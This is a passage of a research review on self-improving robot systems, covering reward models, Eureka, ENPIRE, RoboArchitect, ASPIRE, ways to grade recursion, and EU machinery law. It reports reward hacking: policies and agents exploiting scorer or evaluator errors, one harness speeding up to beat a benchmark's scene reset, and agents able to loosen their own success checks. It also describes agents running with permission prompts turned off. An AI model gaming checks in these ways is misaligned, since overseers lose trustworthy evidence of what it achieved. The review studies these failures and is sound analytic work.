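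Models that grade robots' attempts at a task can make basic errors. *RoboReward* (2026) tests models that grade a finished attempt from 1 to 5. The paper's own model was off by 0.67 of a grade on average, and GPT-5 by 0.81. In one real attempt to open a drawer, the gripper ended up to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave the attempt 5 out of 5. The same model gave 2 out of 5 to an attempt that opened the drawer.

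Those models date from 2025. In November 2026, Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots, chosen to include difficult cases: a motion that has no effect, an object put in the wrong place, a success that is later undone, and a camera angle that hides the result. The best evaluators' final scores were good enough to rank whole attempts and filter training data. Scores given during an attempt were less reliable because they tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task. No evaluator indicated when a video lacked the view needed to judge the result.

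The training data help explain this. Most recordings are successful demonstrations, in which a later frame is nearly always closer to the goal, so a model can do well by tracking the passage of time. Some developers create artificial failures by playing demonstrations backwards, but these differ from real failures, such as a dropped cup, where the motion runs forwards in time.

How much these errors matter depends on how the scores are used. Choosing the best of ten recorded attempts only requires the model to rank them correctly. Training a policy on the scores is riskier because the policy can exploit the model's mistakes, as it can with a world model.

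### How the reward rises while the task fails

Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. Eureka has some protection against this. The arm that waits at the drawer handle earns a high $R$, but its $F$ is close to zero, so the search replaces that reward function with a better one.

The protection fails when $F$ misses the same faults as $R$. For the Go1, $F$ measured only how closely the robot kept to the target speed. The gait with the dragging hip therefore scored well on both, and the search did not reject it. The fault became obvious only when the real robot fell.

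*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives further examples, all in simulation. Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward for walking or crawling, but human raters found all nine unnatural. To check whether the benchmark was at fault, the researchers wrote simple controllers that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well. In a care task, a robot scratching a patient's itch scored highly even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. The only two raters were co-authors of the paper, but the force measurement doesn't depend on their judgment.

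A visual judge may miss such things because force doesn't show in a picture. Human ratings of task completion agreed fairly well with the benchmark for tabletop tasks (a correlation of 0.78), but poorly for care tasks (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). The researchers also found that their vision-language judge had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result, and they had to correct several task descriptions. Eureka's test set has a similar error in its description of a task named DoorCloseInward, which gives the goal as opening a closed door.

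Learned reward models can have the same problem. Liang and colleagues cite tests on a real robot in which such models gave high scores to behaviour that people rejected, which was either unsafe or only looked like the task. They also describe CriticHack, where training against a frozen reward model could raise both the success rate and the number of wrong-object failures, so a rising success rate doesn't prove that the reward is sound.

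Human comments can partly make up for what $F$ doesn't measure. In one Eureka experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in everyday language what should change, and GPT-4 revised the reward using those comments instead of the training statistics. The humanoid then ran slightly slower, but a large majority of 20 people preferred its gait to that of the version optimised for $F$.

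### Which parts of the procedure change

A reward turns experience into feedback, so it is part of the improvement procedure, $\varphi$. Unlike most of the systems described so far, Eureka revises part of $\varphi$, the reward, in response to results and then trains the next policy with the revised version. Han and colleagues accept this as a real link between reward design and later learning, even though the code generator stays fixed.

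The rest of $\varphi$ stays fixed. GPT-4's weights and instructions are the same in round five as in round one, as are the number of candidates, the rule for picking a winner and $F$ itself. The search accumulates only a few lines of reward code for a single task. Finding a good reward for the drawer task does not make the search any better at finding one for the pen task.

There is evidence that improving the search itself would help. In the 14-method comparison, researchers tried 24 variants of RDA's search procedure on four tabletop tasks. The version they kept, ERA-U, ranked above RDA across 21 tasks, and still did when they excluded every task used during development. The better way of writing rewards carried over to new tasks, but the researchers chose which variants to try and which changes to keep.

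## Coding agents that rewrite a robot's control and training software

In Eureka, the language model could rewrite only the reward in the training program. A coding agent can open the whole program, change the learning method, run an experiment and read the logs. In *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley let coding agents do this on real robots. In other projects from the same year, an agent rewrites the robot's harness (the software that runs it) instead of its training program.

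ENPIRE uses up to eight identical stations, each with two arms, several cameras, a workstation and its own coding agent. The main tasks are pushing a T-shaped block onto a target outline (a standard test called Push-T), putting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics card (GPU) in a motherboard, and cutting the end off a zip tie.

### Writing the test first

In ENPIRE's first phase, coding agents write the success check and the reset routine for each task, and people assess the results.

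For the success check, people record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specify how accurate and fast the check must be. The agent writes a program and refines it until it meets those targets. In the zip-tie example, the agent could study the program's mistakes on a held-out set of recordings, but could not train on that set or change how the score was calculated. The finished program finds the strap and head of the zip tie in images from two cameras, checks whether the strap passes through the head, and returns a result within 150 milliseconds. For pins, images alone are less reliable, so the check also uses the gripper's height and the estimated force on it.

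The resets are longer programs. To reset the GPU task, the robot locates the motherboard and the slot, grips the card, checks the gripper's torque to confirm its hold, pulls the card out and carries it to a starting position. Resets also handle the easy part of a task. When the task is inserting pins, fixed code picks up each pin and holds it over the hole, so the policy trains only on the insertion.

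The agents also set safety limits on where the arms may go and how they may move. Crossing a limit ends the attempt as a failure and triggers a reset.

In the second phase the agents can call all of these tools but not edit them, because an agent told to maximise success could otherwise do so by loosening the check. But any mistake in the check also stays, and it affects every later experiment. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that programs for robots are becoming easy to write, while trustworthy evidence about what they do remains hard to get. They cite a test of 13 failure detectors built on vision-language models, in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. (Balanced accuracy averages the scores on successes and failures, so guessing gets 0.5.) ENPIRE's checks are each written for one task and can use force as well as images, so they may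 well do better, but someone still has to verify that.

### Experiments without people

The second phase begins with a short written instruction to each agent. For pins, the instruction is to reach a 100% success rate over 50 consecutive attempts, study different learning methods, and monitor what the other agents are doing. The agent reads research papers, forms a hypothesis, edits the training code and runs the robot. It then reviews the videos and logs to decide what to try next.

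The researchers turned off the usual permission prompts, so nobody approves these steps. They also gave the agents unrestricted internet access. The safety limits and a cap on grip force protect against physical damage. The cap makes a misaligned gripper stall instead of breaking something.

The agents share their work through Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to software. Each one works on its own branch, a separate copy of the code, and can merge a training recipe that worked at another station. In one run on pin insertion, the team tried more than 80 ideas in a little over three hours. The most useful change to the recipe added 10.8 percentage points to the team's average success rate. It was behaviour-cloning regularisation, which keeps reinforcement learning from drifting too far from the demonstrations. In a common form, training looks for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

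$$Q\big(s,\pi(s)\big)-\beta\,\lVert \pi(s)-a_{\text{demo}}\rVert^2$$

where $Q$ estimates how good an action is in situation $s$, $a_{\text{demo}}$ is what the demonstrator did there, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An agent later adjusted the weight of this term and gained another 0.4 points. Mixing demonstrations into the robot's own practice data had already added 3.8 points, and compensating for errors in the arm's controller added 1.3 near the end.

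These are familiar techniques, and an experienced engineer would probably have tried most of them. The agents contributed by quickly finding out which ones this task needed. Part of the improvement may also be noise. The largest single jump on an overview chart on Nvidia's project page, *ENPIRE*, is 12.5 points and is labeled "Re-evaluate", which suggests that it came from repeating a test rather than from a new idea.

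After pin insertion, the researchers had the agents describe how their training recipes had evolved. They then gave these notes to new agents working on GPU insertion, but withheld the earlier recordings, logs and trained policies. The new agents reached a high success rate. The notes are a lasting product of the research and can help with a task for which the trained pin policy would be little use. How much they helped depends on how quickly the same agents would have learned GPU insertion without them.

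### Three agents and eight robots

Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. On a simulated version of Push-T, Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. On a real table, two of the three failed. The simulated block responds to a push the same way every time. On real hardware, friction and the robot's own movements vary between attempts and between stations, so an agent can mistake a lucky run for a better program.

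Accounts of the ranking differ slightly. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* puts Codex ahead in most cases, while Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes Codex and Claude Code as alternating in the lead, with Kimi behind. The software around the language model also mattered. On an easier version of Push-T, Codex with GPT-5.5 was the fastest combination, and Opus 4.7 run in Codex instead of Claude Code was the least efficient.

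In the same easier test, an agent that could look at camera images directly succeeded first. An agent with no access to images came second, ahead of one that had to ask a separate model to describe them. The logs apparently contained enough information for the second agent, and repeated questions slowed the third.

Adding robots made the research faster. With eight stations instead of one, the time to reach the top score on Push-T fell from about five hours to two. Pin insertion took about 40 minutes instead of more than 90. But the eight robots used about 16 robot-hours on Push-T, roughly three times as many as the single robot. Agents in a large team spend more of their time reading one another's branches, and the robots wait while they do.

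The language-model bill rises even faster. Companies charge by the token, a small unit of text that models process. The rate of token use grew roughly in line with the fleet up to four agents, then jumped at eight, and the total needed to produce a successful policy rose far more steeply than the time fell. In ENPIRE, more robots shortened the work but each one contributed less, whereas Wang Xingxing expects a huge test fleet to make Unitree's Rehearsal loop accelerate.

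### What 99% means

Xiao and colleagues' abstract reports a 99% success rate on Push-T, pin insertion and zip-tie cutting. The project page labels this figure "pass@8", which means the robot completed the task within eight attempts. The Decoder repeated the figure without explaining how it was measured.

Suppose that every attempt were independent and succeeded with probability $p$. The chance of at least one success in eight would then be

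$$1-(1-p)^8$$

This equals 0.99 when $p$ is $1-0.01^{1/8}$, or about 0.44, so a policy that fails more often than it succeeds could still score 99%.

The calculation only illustrates the measure, because ENPIRE's attempts are not independent: the robot can respond to each failure when it retries. A pin that almost went in may be easy to push in on the next try, while one that has slipped sideways in the gripper could make all eight attempts fail. A policy that succeeded on the first attempt in 95% of cases and recovered in 80% of the rest would also score 99%, and would be much better than the one in the calculation.

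Xiao and colleagues chose this measure because they consider recovery from mistakes essential for delicate work. That is reasonable for a robot that can safely try again, but a factory planning its output would also need to know how often the first attempt works and how long retries take.

The target of 50 successes in a row is demanding, but a policy can still reach it partly by luck. A policy with a true success rate of 95% would succeed 50 times in a row about 8% of the time, and an agent that keeps testing gets many chances to see such a run.

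### Moving the experiments into simulation

Clark calls ENPIRE a "crude self-improvement loop" and points out that it works only on tasks that software can score and reset. More complicated tasks would probably need people again.

*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce the number of physical attempts. Its agent first builds a rough simulation of the workspace from a photograph. In the simulation, it invents tasks, writes a success check for each one, and looks for and repairs weaknesses in a "toolbox" of perception and movement programs. It regularly retests earlier tasks so that a repair doesn't undo an old skill.

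The real robot moves only after this. After each physical attempt, the software replays the same program in simulation, and the agent corrects the simulator if the replay doesn't reproduce the behaviour that mattered from the attempt. The agent then tries several repairs in the corrected simulation and chooses one for the next physical attempt. A person can supervise all the robot's work in one short session.

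With ten minutes of robot time per task, this produced 26 successes in 30 trials of towel folding, barcode scanning and plate handling, compared with three for the best alternative. Letting the agent write its own success checks is less risky here than it would be in ENPIRE, because the final test on the real robot is separate from those checks.

### RoboArchitect and the harness

SimEX changes the programs that a robot runs, and leaves no newly trained policy behind. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboArchitect*, apply the same idea to the software around an existing policy. RoboArchitect edits how the robot acts, whereas ENPIRE's main work on pin insertion is to edit how the robot is trained. (The boundary isn't perfectly clean, because ENPIRE's agents solved Push-T by writing control code and no network was trained.)

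RoboArchitect begins with a harness that only passes the policy's movements to the arm. The robot attempts a set of training episodes in simulation, and a coding agent using Claude Opus 5 examines the recordings, diagnoses the failures and rewrites the harness. The new version can follow the policy, call separate vision models or move the arm directly. It replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the same episodes. After at most five rounds, the researchers test the final harness on scenes or tasks the agent never saw.

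Across ten pairings of a policy with a benchmark, the rewritten harnesses raised average success on unseen scenes from 9.7% to 43.3%. On unseen tasks, the average was 12.7% before the rewriting and 40.2% after it. No model's weights changed. Results varied widely between pairings, as these five show.

| Benchmark and policy | Unseen scenes | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv WidowX, X-VLA | 0.0% → 87.5% | 0.0% → 66.7% |
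| VLABench, X-VLA | 7.3% → 52.6% | 1.2% → 72.5% |
| RoboCerebra, SmolVLA | 20.0% → 49.3% | 26.0% → 80.0% |
| LIBERO-Pro, π0.5 | 8.0% → 24.0% | 0.0% → 2.5% |
| RoboCasa, RLDX-1 | 27.9% → 27.8% | 73.5% → 77.5% |

(The VLABench figures give partial credit for unfinished tasks.)

In the top two rows, the policy had never trained on the benchmark and was practically useless. On WidowX it commanded a fully open gripper at every step. The agent noticed this and wrote a harness that ignored the policy, found objects with vision models and calculated the grasps itself. These two pairings account for about 40% of the total gain on unseen scenes and half of it on unseen tasks. Without them, the average still rises from about 11% to 37% on unseen scenes and from about 16% to 33% on unseen tasks, so the harness also helps when it uses the policy for part of the task.

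One repair was for a policy that kept driving the arm into a juice carton. The camera image hardly changed while the arm was stuck, so the policy kept giving the same command. The revised harness compares the commanded movement with the actual one and lifts the arm clear when they disagree for too long. Another repair was for a policy that reached for the place where a moka pot had stood in its training data and closed the gripper on a frying pan. The new harness locates the pot first and moves the gripper there.

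The agent also designed a memory that the harness fills in while the robot works. One version stores how far down an object the fingers were when a grasp succeeded, as a fraction of the object's height. Closing the fingers at 18% of a carrot's height failed to lift it, but 45% worked for the carrot and also for an aubergine. Each test starts with an empty memory, so the robot must collect this experience again, but the agent's choice of what to record carries over.

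Some of what a harness learns applies only to the test. Unlike a real kitchen, RoboCerebra resets its scene every 150 steps. One harness recorded this interval and sped up to finish placing objects before the next reset.

The rule for accepting revisions can also let through changes that help on the training episodes but not elsewhere. When the researchers developed one harness for several kinds of robot, later revisions raised its WidowX score on the training pool from 65.8% to 68.3% but lowered it on the standard test from 45.8% to 24.0%. The average score across all the robots still improved on both the training pool and the standard test.

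Rewriting a harness takes little time and money compared with collecting demonstrations. Five rounds of rewriting took under six hours of the coding model's time and cost less than $150 on average. In three of four direct comparisons, a general policy with the new harness did better than the same policy given further training on the benchmark. But Wu and colleagues ran every test in simulation, so they have not yet shown that a harness developed this way works on a real arm.

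### ASPIRE's library of repairs

RoboArchitect produces one harness for each setting. ASPIRE, the system behind the radio-fetching robot described earlier, reuses what it learns on one task in later tasks. Its coding agents write complete control programs and share a library of short guides to repairs that worked, some of which include a sketch of the code. Zhou and colleagues count this library as part of the harness because an agent consults it when writing a program for a new task. They count ENPIRE's training code as part of the improvement procedure instead.

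To test the library, Lu and colleagues filled it with repairs from 90 short simulated tasks, then gave the agent longer, unfamiliar tasks. The agent wrote one program for each, without debugging. The programs succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 4% for an earlier coding agent that was allowed to retry. Success rose steadily as the library grew, which is good evidence that the stored repairs themselves were useful.

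A full library can also help with old tasks. Agents retried five tasks that had gone badly when the library was still small. They went from no successes in 50 trials to 36 at putting a bottle in a drawer and closing the drawer, but still had none at putting a mug in a microwave.

Repairs found in simulation saved work on a real two-armed robot too, even though it had different arms and different control software.

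| Real task | Successes without the guide | With the guide | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bowl on a plate | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 8.7 → 5.1 |
| Lift a drink can | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 61.9 → 6.6 |
| Open and push a drawer | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 334.9 → 81.7 |

In each case, the agent still had to debug its program on the robot, and the guide mainly helped it know where to look.

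Lu and colleagues also had an agent learn on the real robot by solving a Rubik's Cube. The first attempt failed after 51 minutes, and the next two succeeded in 39 and 77 minutes. The last attempt needed many more turns, but the time per completed turn fell across the three attempts, from about 17 minutes to eight and then three. Some of that drop may be because the time spent inspecting the cube was spread over more turns. A person gave the initial guidance, scrambled the cube and reset the scene between attempts.

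A separate agent checks each repair before it goes into the library, but nobody checks it again. Later checks are needed because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, old entries may become misleading as the library grows.

### The model that does the editing

ENPIRE, RoboArchitect and ASPIRE improve the robot's code or policy, but not the outside language model that does the editing. The agents may leave behind useful notes, but the model that reads them has the same weights as before.

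Lu and colleagues tested how much depends on that model by changing only the model. On ten simulated tasks with rearranged objects, and starting from an empty library, ASPIRE succeeded 56% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, 99% with Claude Opus 5.5, and 15% with the small model GPT-6 Luna. These differences came from the training done by the companies that made the models, and the weaker agents did not make up for them by debugging.

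One task was to put a book under a shelf that was too low for a gripper holding the book upright. Opus 4.6 carried the book above the cabinet, got stuck, and never succeeded in 50 trials. Opus 5 laid the book flat but usually put it in the wrong compartment. Opus 5.5 wrote a program that knocked the book over without grasping it and pushed it under the shelf, which worked 68% of the time.

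## What each system changes, and whether any is recursive

Like ASPIRE with its language model, every system described so far has some part that its own experience doesn't change.

| System | What changes | Does it last? | What scores the attempts | What people supply | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Rehearsal | Control code | Yes, as described | An evaluation system | Some of the scoring | The evaluation and selection rule, as far as disclosed |
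| RMA | An estimate of load and ground | No, a second at most | Nothing during use | Nothing during use | All weights |
| RoboTTT | Fast weights | Until the episode ends | Nothing during use | Corrections in earlier training | Slow weights, update rule |
| RL Token | A small controller | Yes | A person | Demonstrations, verdicts, takeovers | The VLA, learning method |
| Lipson group's self-models | The model of the body | Yes | Match with sensors or cameras | In later work, the decision to retrain | Planner, training method |
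| Ghasemipour and colleagues' robots | The policy | Yes | A frozen copy of the model | Demonstrations, tidying, when to stop | Scorer, update rule |
| MEDAL++ | Two policies and their reward classifiers | Yes | The classifiers | Demonstrations, occasional resets | Training rules |
| RoboCat | The next generalist | Yes | Success detectors | Demonstrations, labels | Training recipe |
| RECAP | Policy and value function | Yes | People, then the value function | Demonstrations, corrections, verdicts, resets | Training recipe |
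| Collective Experience Learning | The shared policy | Yes | Operators | Earlier teaching, verdicts, resets | Search and weighting formulas |
| FIND | A small correcting policy | Yes | A vision-language model | Demonstrations, task list, some resets | The VLA, task-choice formula |
| POET | Obstacle courses and walkers | Yes | The simulator | The starting rules | Those rules |
| VLAW | Policy and world model | Yes | People, then a tuned model | Verdicts, resets | Training recipe |
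| Eureka | Reward code | Yes, for that task | A formula people wrote | Task description, the formula | Language model, search rule |
| ENPIRE | Training code and policy | Yes | Programs that people checked | Example recordings, goals | Scoring, resets, language model |
| RoboArchitect | The harness | Yes | The simulator | Tasks | Policy, language model, acceptance rule |
| ASPIRE | A library of repairs | Yes | A separate agent's rerun | Tasks | Language model, admission rule |

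RMA and RoboTTT lose what they learn, while the other systems keep it. In most rows, the lasting change is to a policy, a body model or some other part of the learner. Eureka also changes a reward function, ENPIRE changes training code, and VLAW changes a world model used for practice, all of which are parts of the improvement procedure.

Every row has an entry in the last column, but that doesn't settle whether a system is recursive. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its language model frozen, but its gains lasted longer when improved agents made the modifications. Luo and colleagues therefore ask whether earlier revisions improve the component that makes later ones, and allow the rest of the system to stay fixed.

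### Three ways to grade the evidence

Three surveys from October 2026 offer ways to grade self-improving systems. One, by Han and colleagues, uses four levels of evidence. At L0, a reset erases the change. At L1, the robot does better in later, independent attempts. At L2, the system has revised part of its own improvement procedure and used the revision in later learning. L3 requires a controlled test showing that the revised procedure produces better learning than the old one.

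Zhou and colleagues define six levels, based on what an update changes and how widely the gain holds. At L1, the update changes the models and harness that the robot works with, and at L2 it changes the improvement procedure. Both require a gain on the same task. L3 and L4 cover the same two kinds of change, but the gain has to hold on different tasks. L5 also requires independent evidence that each revised procedure produces a better robot than the previous procedure did. Tasks count as the same if they need the same skills in the same order, so grasping a cup from a table and grasping one from the top of a cabinet are the same task. Taking a cup out of a closed cabinet is a different task, because the robot must first open the door.

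Luo and colleagues grade claims, each defined by the comparison that would establish it:

- The system acts better than before.
- Something it kept helps a later learner.
- A revised procedure teaches better than the old one.
- What the improver learned from earlier repairs helps it write better procedures (R1).
- The improved improver produces a still better version of itself (R2).

Here too, the improver is whatever revises the procedure. Only the last two claims count as recursion.

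The surveys' rules give four of the systems these grades, though the surveys don't state every grade outright.

| System | Han and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMA | L0 | L0 | Background only |
| RECAP | L1 | L0 | Better behaviour |
| ASPIRE | L1 | L3 | Help for later learning |
| Eureka | L2 | L2 | A better procedure |

### Where the surveys disagree

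RECAP's robots kept what they learned, which is enough for L1 on Han and colleagues' scale, where the level doesn't depend on human help. Zhou and colleagues put a system at L0 if its lasting changes depend on people correcting the robot or labelling its attempts. RECAP is therefore at L0 on their scale, and so is Collective Experience Learning, because operators judged every attempt. This puts Collective Experience Learning's phone-packing fleet at the same level as RMA, which makes no lasting changes.

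Zhou and colleagues do this deliberately, so that only autonomous improvement counts toward their higher levels. The levels therefore show reasonably well who did the improving, but they are a poor measure of how much the robot gained. They also leave it unclear how to count resets done by people. FIND, for example, needed people to restore the scene occasionally, but not to score its practice.

Eureka is at L2 on both surveys' scales, but the surveys differ on whether it is recursive. Han and colleagues count it as recursive within one component because it revises its rewards, whether or not the revisions help. Zhou and colleagues reserve the term for systems whose revised procedures produce better robots across tasks, and Eureka searched for a separate reward for each of its 29 tasks. Luo and colleagues classify the language model that writes the rewards as an improver whose knowledge doesn't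 change, so on their account Eureka can show a better procedure but not recursion.

The surveys also disagree about what counts as revising a procedure. MEDAL++, for example, keeps retraining the classifiers that score its attempts. Zhou and colleagues treat this kind of retraining as part of the existing procedure, because the rule for training the classifiers stays the same. Luo and colleagues count a retrained scorer as a local improvement to the procedure if policies learn better from it. Their example is FIERCE, which updates its scorer as the policy changes. It did better than a version with a frozen scorer, but each version was trained only once.

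The two groups also differ on simulated evidence. Zhou and colleagues accept experience from a physics simulator, but not changes that come only from a learned world model. Luo and colleagues require direct evidence about physical recursion to come from physical systems, which would exclude RoboArchitect's results and nearly all of Eureka's.

### Comparing two procedures

Suppose a robot succeeds at a task 40% of the time, and its software has just revised the procedure that trains it. Researchers make two identical copies of the robot's policy, memory and settings, and train each with the same budget. The copy trained under the old procedure reaches 70%, and the copy trained under the revised procedure reaches 76%.

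Han and colleagues define the gain from a procedure $\varphi$ as

$$G(\varphi)=J\big(U_\varphi^B(x_0)\big)-J(x_0)$$

where $x_0$ is the shared starting point, $U_\varphi^B$ is a full run of training within budget $B$, and $J$ is the success rate on tests that played no part in developing either procedure. In this invented example, the old procedure gains 30 points and the revised one gains 36, so the revision is worth 6.

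A before-and-after comparison would show only the rise from 40% to 76%, though 30 of those 36 points would have come without the revision. Comparing successive rounds doesn't isolate the revision's effect either. If the robot went from 40% to 70% in the first round and from 70% to 85% in the second, the smaller second gain could mean that the revised procedure was worse or that the remaining failures were harder to fix. Telling these apart would require running the old procedure from 70% as well.

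Success at a task is also a weak guide to how well a system will improve. The two cube-grasping specialists described at the start were equally successful, but one produced much better training data. Luo and colleagues cite similar evidence from software. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a relative of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's own test score correlated only weakly (0.27 to 0.44) with how good its self-modified descendants were.

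If both procedures train on the same recordings, the comparison shows which makes better use of them, but not which is better at choosing what to practise. Han and colleagues therefore propose a second test in which each procedure collects its own data, with the same limits on robot time, computing, human help and resets. They also require the revised procedure to improve the robot's performance. If the robot started at 40%, and the old procedure took it to 30% and the revised one to 36%, the revised procedure would lead by 6 points even though both had made the robot worse.

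A 6-point difference could easily arise by chance, because with 50 test attempts for each copy, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 440 attempts for each copy, and researchers would still need to repeat the training to measure variation between runs. They also need a record of where the revision came from, since an engineer could write a procedure that gains the same 6 points.

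World-VLA-Loop, a system that Luo and colleagues review, comes fairly close to this kind of comparison on real robots. It retrains its world model after each round but starts the policy from the same point every time. On two tasks, the second round ended 13.3 percentage points higher than the first. But the retrained model had data from more real attempts, so the budgets were not equal.

A repeatable gain of 6 points from a revision that the system made and kept would meet the criteria for Han and colleagues' highest level. But it would establish only the third of Luo and colleagues' five claims, because a system can find one good revision without getting better at finding the next.

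### Systems that claim recursion

As of October 2026, none of the surveys identifies a physical system shown to get better at improving itself. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the literature they reviewed does not demonstrate physical recursive self-improvement. Luo and colleagues examine 15 robot systems whose developers use the term and find that none establishes R1 or R2. Han and colleagues are less explicit, but they leave the controlled comparison of procedures to future research.

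RoboRSI's name is one of the most direct references to recursive self-improvement. Bai and colleagues describe it as a group of agents, with roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer, that maintain a tree of skills and turn reliable sequences of tool calls into code. On four benchmarks it scored 2.7 to 11.0 points higher than an agent that didn't adapt. Luo and colleagues credit it with better behaviour because this shows that its adaptations helped with the tasks, but the result doesn't show that earlier adaptations improved later ones.

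EmbodiedRSI chooses experiments to test competing explanations of a failure, and it also learns which memories are worth keeping for later improvement. On unfamiliar simulated kitchen tasks, it succeeded 71.3% of the time with this learned rule and 61.7% with a rule based on retrieval. The result is relevant to recursion because the memories guide later revisions, but it doesn't test R1, which would require comparing the same improver with and without what it had learned.

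PhysicalRSI 1.0 uses a frozen foundation model to propose changes to a robot's harness, test them and pass on the best ones. In mid-October, Bai and colleagues described it as a preview release without a paper. On a RoboDojo benchmark leaderboard dated 28 September, it completed 31.38% of attempts, the highest of six results that Han and colleagues list. GPT-6 Astra, used directly as an agent, completed 22.48%. Han and colleagues point out that such scores measure skill at the tasks. Hu and colleagues' library of programs scored far higher on the same benchmark, although the agent that wrote it never changed.

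PhysEvo comes closest of the 15 to a recursive design. One of its agents revises the tools and skills of the agent that does the task, and also the diagnostic tools that it uses itself to find faults. PhysEvo scored 62.0% on new RoboDojo layouts, compared with 47.2% for the best published alternative, and a real arm succeeded in 84% of 25 trials. Luo and colleagues call it the clearest physical case of an improver that edits its own tools. Nobody has yet run PhysEvo with its diagnostic tools frozen, so we don't know how much revising them contributes to its results.

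HARBOR keeps lessons from earlier rounds of reward design, though the paper doesn't call this recursive. With these lessons, it redesigned the reward for a simulated block-stacking task in 30 minutes instead of four hours. But it may have been reusing an old answer, since it had already worked on the same task and was never run with its memory frozen for comparison.

The best controlled result is also from simulation. In *Hyperagents*, a system designed rewards for a simulated four-legged robot. Its median test score was 0.372 when the part that modifies the system could also improve itself, and 0.213 when that part stayed in its original form, with five runs of each. This is good evidence that letting the part improve itself helped, but it doesn't show which improvements made the difference, and the rewards weren't used to train a real robot.

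### When repeated revision stalls

Some experiments have tested repeated revision and found little or no benefit. The clearest robotics example is the 123 rounds of automated work on a simulated kitchen task. The agent's changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the target task. Luo and colleagues give several reasons: the robot's perception couldn't represent a spatial relation that the task required, learning concentrated on the first step of long sequences, and the agent exploited errors in the evaluator. More rounds would not have fixed the perception problem, because the agent was improving a different part of the system.

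Experience can also transfer badly. In MC-EvoBench, a benchmark based on the video game *Minecraft*, an agent carried memories from related tasks into a new world. Its success rate at reaching the stone-tool stage fell from 15% to 5%, and such memories showed no stable benefit across five runs.

Software agents have had mixed results at improving other agents. AIDE² used an outer agent to rewrite a research agent, and the accepted changes carried over to four new benchmarks. But when the improved research agent served as the outer agent, it scored 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the version people had designed, a result the developers call inconclusive.

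VERSE is an optimiser that revises its own prompts and tools as well as another agent's. None of its self-revisions beat the starting version when it had no tests that ran the code. With such tests, it solved 41.05% of new software tasks, compared with 39.20% for an optimiser that didn't revise itself. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could easily be noise.

Han and colleagues caution that failures like these show when improvement breaks down and do not refute recursion in general. But the failures make it harder to assume that a loop will speed up just because it keeps running.

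### A two-round test on real robots

Luo and colleagues propose a test for both R1 and R2. It starts with an improver, such as a reward-writing agent, that has learned from earlier repairs. In the first round, the researchers give the agent new failures and have it write one training procedure using the lessons from those repairs and another without them. They use each procedure to train an identical copy of the robot's policy. If the copies start at 40% and reach 76% with the lessons and 70% without, the lessons added 6 points, and the agent has passed R1.

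In the second round, the agent revises itself twice from the same starting version, using records of further repairs, once with the lessons it had acquired and once without them. Each revised agent then writes a training procedure for the same failures as before, and another copy of the policy trains under each procedure. Suppose the policies reach 81% with the lessons and 77% without. The 81% is higher than the 76% the agent achieved before the revision, so the revision was an improvement. It is also higher than 77%, so the lessons contributed. If these differences hold up in repeated runs, the agent has passed R2.

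The failures must be new to the agent, or it could succeed by remembering old fixes. The check that decides whether an attempt succeeded must be out of the agent's reach. The lessons must also be removable, which is easy if they are in a file of notes. If they are in the agent's weights, restoring the earlier weights changes the agent itself, and Luo and colleagues have no ready-made control for that case.

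The test needs four policies trained on hardware, or about 1,200 attempts at 300 per policy, the number FIERCE used. A single arm at FIND's pace would take about 16 hours, and the 96-robot phone-packing fleet could finish in under an hour. Testing the four policies precisely enough to detect a 6-point difference would take another 1,760 attempts, and the whole experiment would need repeating with different training runs and kinds of failure.

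Building up the agent's experience beforehand will probably take longer. Each repair it learns from needs at least one round of training and physical trials to show whether the repair worked. If every round took 300 attempts, 50 repairs would take 15,000 attempts, or more than eight days of continuous work for one arm at FIND's pace.

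## "Self-evolving behaviour" in European machinery law

In European machinery law, the phrase "self-evolving behaviour", which is similar to "self-improvement", will help decide whether a manufacturer may certify its own machine. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold or put into service in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It exempts machines built for research and used temporarily in laboratories, so it would not cover most of the robots described so far until someone sold them.

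### What the phrase triggers

Part A of the Regulation's Annex I lists products that need an outside check. These include safety components that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", rely on machine learning and perform a safety function. The next entry covers machines with such systems built in, but only for those systems. A safety function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone comes near, protects people and could increase a risk if it failed.

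For machines outside Annex I, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment, the process of showing that a product meets the legal requirements. For products in Part A of that annex, a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must take part. Gorenflos López (2025), in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German manufacturers' association VDMA, lists three routes: the notified body can examine a sample of the design, assess the manufacturer's whole quality system, or examine each machine individually.

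The rule for products in Part B of Annex I is milder. According to the *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) of the European Commission's expert group on machinery, manufacturers can certify these products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU accepts as evidence of compliance) that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they need a notified body here too.

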